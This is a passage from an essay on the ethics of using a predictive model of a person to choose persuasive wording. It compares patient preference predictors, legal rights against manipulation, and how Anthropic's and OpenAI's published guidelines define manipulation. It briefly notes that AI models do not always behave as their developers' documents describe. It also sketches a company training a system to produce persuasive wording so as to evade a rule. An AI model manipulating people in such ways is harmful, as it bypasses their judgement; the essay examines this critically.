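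Withdrawing consent is also difficult. Ben can ask Ana to delete the model, but she will remember what she learned from it, just as a chess player who has practised against a model of an opponent will remember the opponent's weaknesses.

### Models that speak for someone

Doctors can't ask an unconscious patient which treatment they want. Relatives usually decide instead, and a 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that they wrongly predict the patient's choice about a third of the time. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", a program that would estimate the patient's choice from what similar people say they want. Brian Earp and colleagues later proposed a personalised version that could learn from the patient's own writing.

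The predictor is much less worrying than Ana's use of her model. If Ben were unconscious, his doctors would use the prediction to do what he would have chosen. Ana uses her model to work out what to say to get him to choose what she wants. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that the long history of legal proxies, such as people with power of attorney, could help with the ethics of models that stand in for someone. A proxy is supposed to act on the person's wishes, and others can hold the proxy to account for failing to do so.

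But the same search is possible here. Suppose Ben's answer about a feeding tube depends on the question's wording. A relative who wanted a particular answer could try different wordings on the predictor until it produced that answer, and the questions would harm only Ben. The hospital could prevent this by fixing the wording in advance and allowing one attempt. It could also ask people while they are well whether they want a program to speak for them, and which relative should be able to overrule it.

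The predictor also shouldn't replace a conversation that could still take place. Even a confident prediction that Ben wouldn't mind is not his consent.

### Predicting a reaction and choosing words by it

Another possible rule would let Ana have and consult the model of Ben, but not choose a message by what it will make him believe. OpenAI once had a similar rule. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* reports that the first version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document describing how it wants its AI models to behave, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind".

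Good teachers model a student's mind and choose their words by the predicted effect on what the student believes. Banning this would rule out good teaching, though a ban is attractive because it leaves listeners to decide what to make of the information they are given. Suppose a boy thinks that 0.35 is more than 0.4, because 35 is more than 4. His teacher works this out from his mistakes. She predicts that repeating the rule about decimal places will only bore him, but that he will see the point if she asks whether he would rather have 35 pence or 40.

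An adviser who didn't care what people ended up believing would also explain things badly. If an AI found that a common treatment was dangerous, its users would need it to notice what they had misunderstood and explain it again. It would be hard for the AI to do this without wanting them to reach a particular conclusion, at least about the facts.

A better version of the rule would let an adviser choose words that help someone to judge, but not words that merely get him to agree. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the method would work equally well for a false conclusion. The question about pence helps the boy to judge because 35 pence is less than 40, and the teacher would find it very hard to teach him the opposite with the same question. But if she praised him warmly whenever he gave the answer she wanted, she could teach him either answer.

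Ana could apply this by choosing the message that would help Ben score highest on a quiz about smoking. The quiz would have to include facts that don't help her case, such as the lower rate of Parkinson's disease among smokers. She would then let him decide what the facts meant for him. But the quiz would reflect the beliefs of whoever wrote it. A sincere conspiracy theorist also wants people to understand, and people who believed the conspiracy would score highest on his quiz. It would help if Ben, or someone with no stake in whether he smokes, chose the questions.

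A company could also comply with this rule while defeating its purpose. It might forbid its system to use predictions when writing a message, but train it beforehand on which messages people had agreed with. The system would then tend to produce persuasive wording without using predictions, so the rule would have to cover training as well as individual messages.

### A legal right

If Ben had a legal right not to be manipulated, he wouldn't have to rely on Ana's restraint. Sunstein has proposed such a right, partly on the grounds that manipulators can resemble thieves. He writes in his book that liars and deceivers often try to take people's money, time, votes or sympathy without their consent.

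A law against manipulation has to define what it forbids. Sunstein lists eight cases and asks which of them are manipulative. In one, a hotel advertises rooms at $200 a night and leaves out $90 of compulsory fees. In another, a father urges his adult child to visit by mentioning all the years he spent raising the child and how little time he may have left. In a third, a government requires frightening pictures on cigarette packets. Few people would want courts to rule on what the father said, and a broad right not to be manipulated might be used to challenge the pictures, which many people think are justified.

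Sunstein acknowledged this problem in an earlier article, *Manipulation as Theft* (2022). He thought a general legal right risked being vague and too broad, and that it was probably best to start by banning particular practices. For example, a law could require the hotel to give the full price, and anyone could check whether it complied. This approach is sensible, but it wouldn't help Ben, because Ana hasn't taken his money or hidden a fee. The EU's AI Act wouldn't help him either, because its ban on manipulative systems requires significant harm.

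A right to mental integrity might cover more. The philosophers Thomas Douglas and Lisa Forsberg have described it as a counterpart to the right to bodily integrity, which protects people from significant bodily interference they haven't consented to. A surgeon who operates on patients against their will violates that right even if the operation cures them. If minds had the same protection, Ben could complain about what Ana did even though it made him healthier. He could also waive the right, as patients do before surgery, so the variant would be acceptable.

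The comparison is less helpful for deciding what counts as interference. It is usually clear when someone has cut into a body, but every conversation changes the minds of the people in it. A court could apply the right only to influences that bypass reason, such as a drug or a subliminal message. That rule would be clear enough, but it probably wouldn't cover a modelled request, which Ben reads, understands and answers.

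Manipulation would also be hard to prove. Ben has only a polite message, while the thousands of phrasings Ana rejected are on her computer. A law requiring people to keep records of how they used such models would be easier to enforce than a law against manipulation, because an inspector could look for missing records without first deciding what manipulation is.

### What developers tell their models

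Companies that make AI systems can adopt rules sooner than legislatures can. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have. It defines manipulation as trying to influence someone's beliefs or actions through illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency". Claude may share evidence, give demonstrations and arguments, and appeal to emotion or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

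This is mainly a test of how the influence affects judgement. It would allow the message about Ben's daughter if he agreed because he loves her, and forbid it if he agreed because he can't resist a deadline. Claude would therefore need to know why a message would work, as well as whether it would.

Anthropic also includes a version of the disclosure test. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it was trying to influence him, or expects that he would be upset to find out, this is "a red flag for manipulation". This test applies to case 6 even if the definition doesn't, because Ben would probably be upset about the thousands of rejected messages even if the one he got appealed to a good reason.

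The honesty rules apply only to what Claude itself asserts. If Ana asked Claude to help her find the words that would make Ben give in, Claude would follow a separate part of the document and weigh the likely harms and benefits of helping. Ben's health would count in favour of helping. So Claude has a stricter rule about manipulating the person it is talking to than about helping that person manipulate somebody else. The difference is partly justified because people ask for help with persuasion all the time and most of it is harmless, but Ben isn't in the conversation and can't object.

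OpenAI puts more weight on whose purposes the influence serves. In its *Model Spec* (2025), it commits not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. *Our approach to the Model Spec* refers to another commitment, to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. That commitment would rule out something like the gum maker's payments in case 3, but it gives less guidance on case 6, where Ana wants only what is good for Ben.

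OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the document now rests on five values, including human agency. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that this value includes helping users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals.

The revision also covers how a model may use information about a particular person. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of someone comparing job offers who once mentioned wanting predictable hours. The model may take this into account as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it. This form of disclosure is more useful than a general notice that the system personalises its answers, because the person can see which fact about them affected the advice.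 The model also shouldn't adopt a viewpoint merely because the person is likely to want to hear it.

But the job offers are an easy case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't show what the model should do when considerations conflict. A better test would be a case where a model has information showing that someone is lonely and that mentioning friendly colleagues would settle her choice.

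These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and both companies admit that the models don't always behave that way. The companies can also rewrite the documents at any time. OpenAI's rule about not changing anyone's mind was only a default.

### When Ben asks for it

The table shows what each rule implies for case 6 and the variant. For the developers' rules, an AI takes Ana's place.

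| Rule | Ana searches the model without telling Ben | Ben asks her to |
|---|---|---|
| No detailed models | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| One approved purpose | Forbidden, unless the purpose is to persuade him | Allowed if helping him stop is the purpose |
| Consent of the person modelled | Forbidden | Allowed |
| No choosing words by their effect on belief | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Bans on particular practices | Probably allowed | Allowed |
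| Right to mental integrity | Unclear | Allowed |
| Anthropic's constitution | Forbidden if the wording exploits a weakness; otherwise suspicious | Less suspicious, but she may still not exploit a weakness |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Unclear, since much depends on what counts as manipulation | Probably allowed, since it serves his own goal |

Anthropic's rule may be too strict in the variant. Some people set their clocks ten minutes fast to avoid being late. This works even though they know the clock is wrong, because they react to the time they see before they remember. Similarly, if Ben can't resist a deadline, he might be glad to have Ana use this against his smoking, because he would be using his own weakness for his own purpose.

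He should still be careful about what he asks for. "Use the model to get me to stop smoking" limits Ana to one subject but leaves open whether she may frighten him or bring up his dead father. He could rule out certain topics, set an end date, and ask her to keep a record of the messages she considered for him to read afterwards. Ana shouldn't use the model to help him choose these terms.

The hardest term to settle is what happens if he changes his mind. Suppose that on Friday night he tells her to switch the model off because he wants a cigarette. If she ignores him, she is using it on him against his will, but if she switches it off for good, the arrangement ends at his first strong craving, which is when he wanted help. She could switch it off at once and ask him again the next morning, in her own words.
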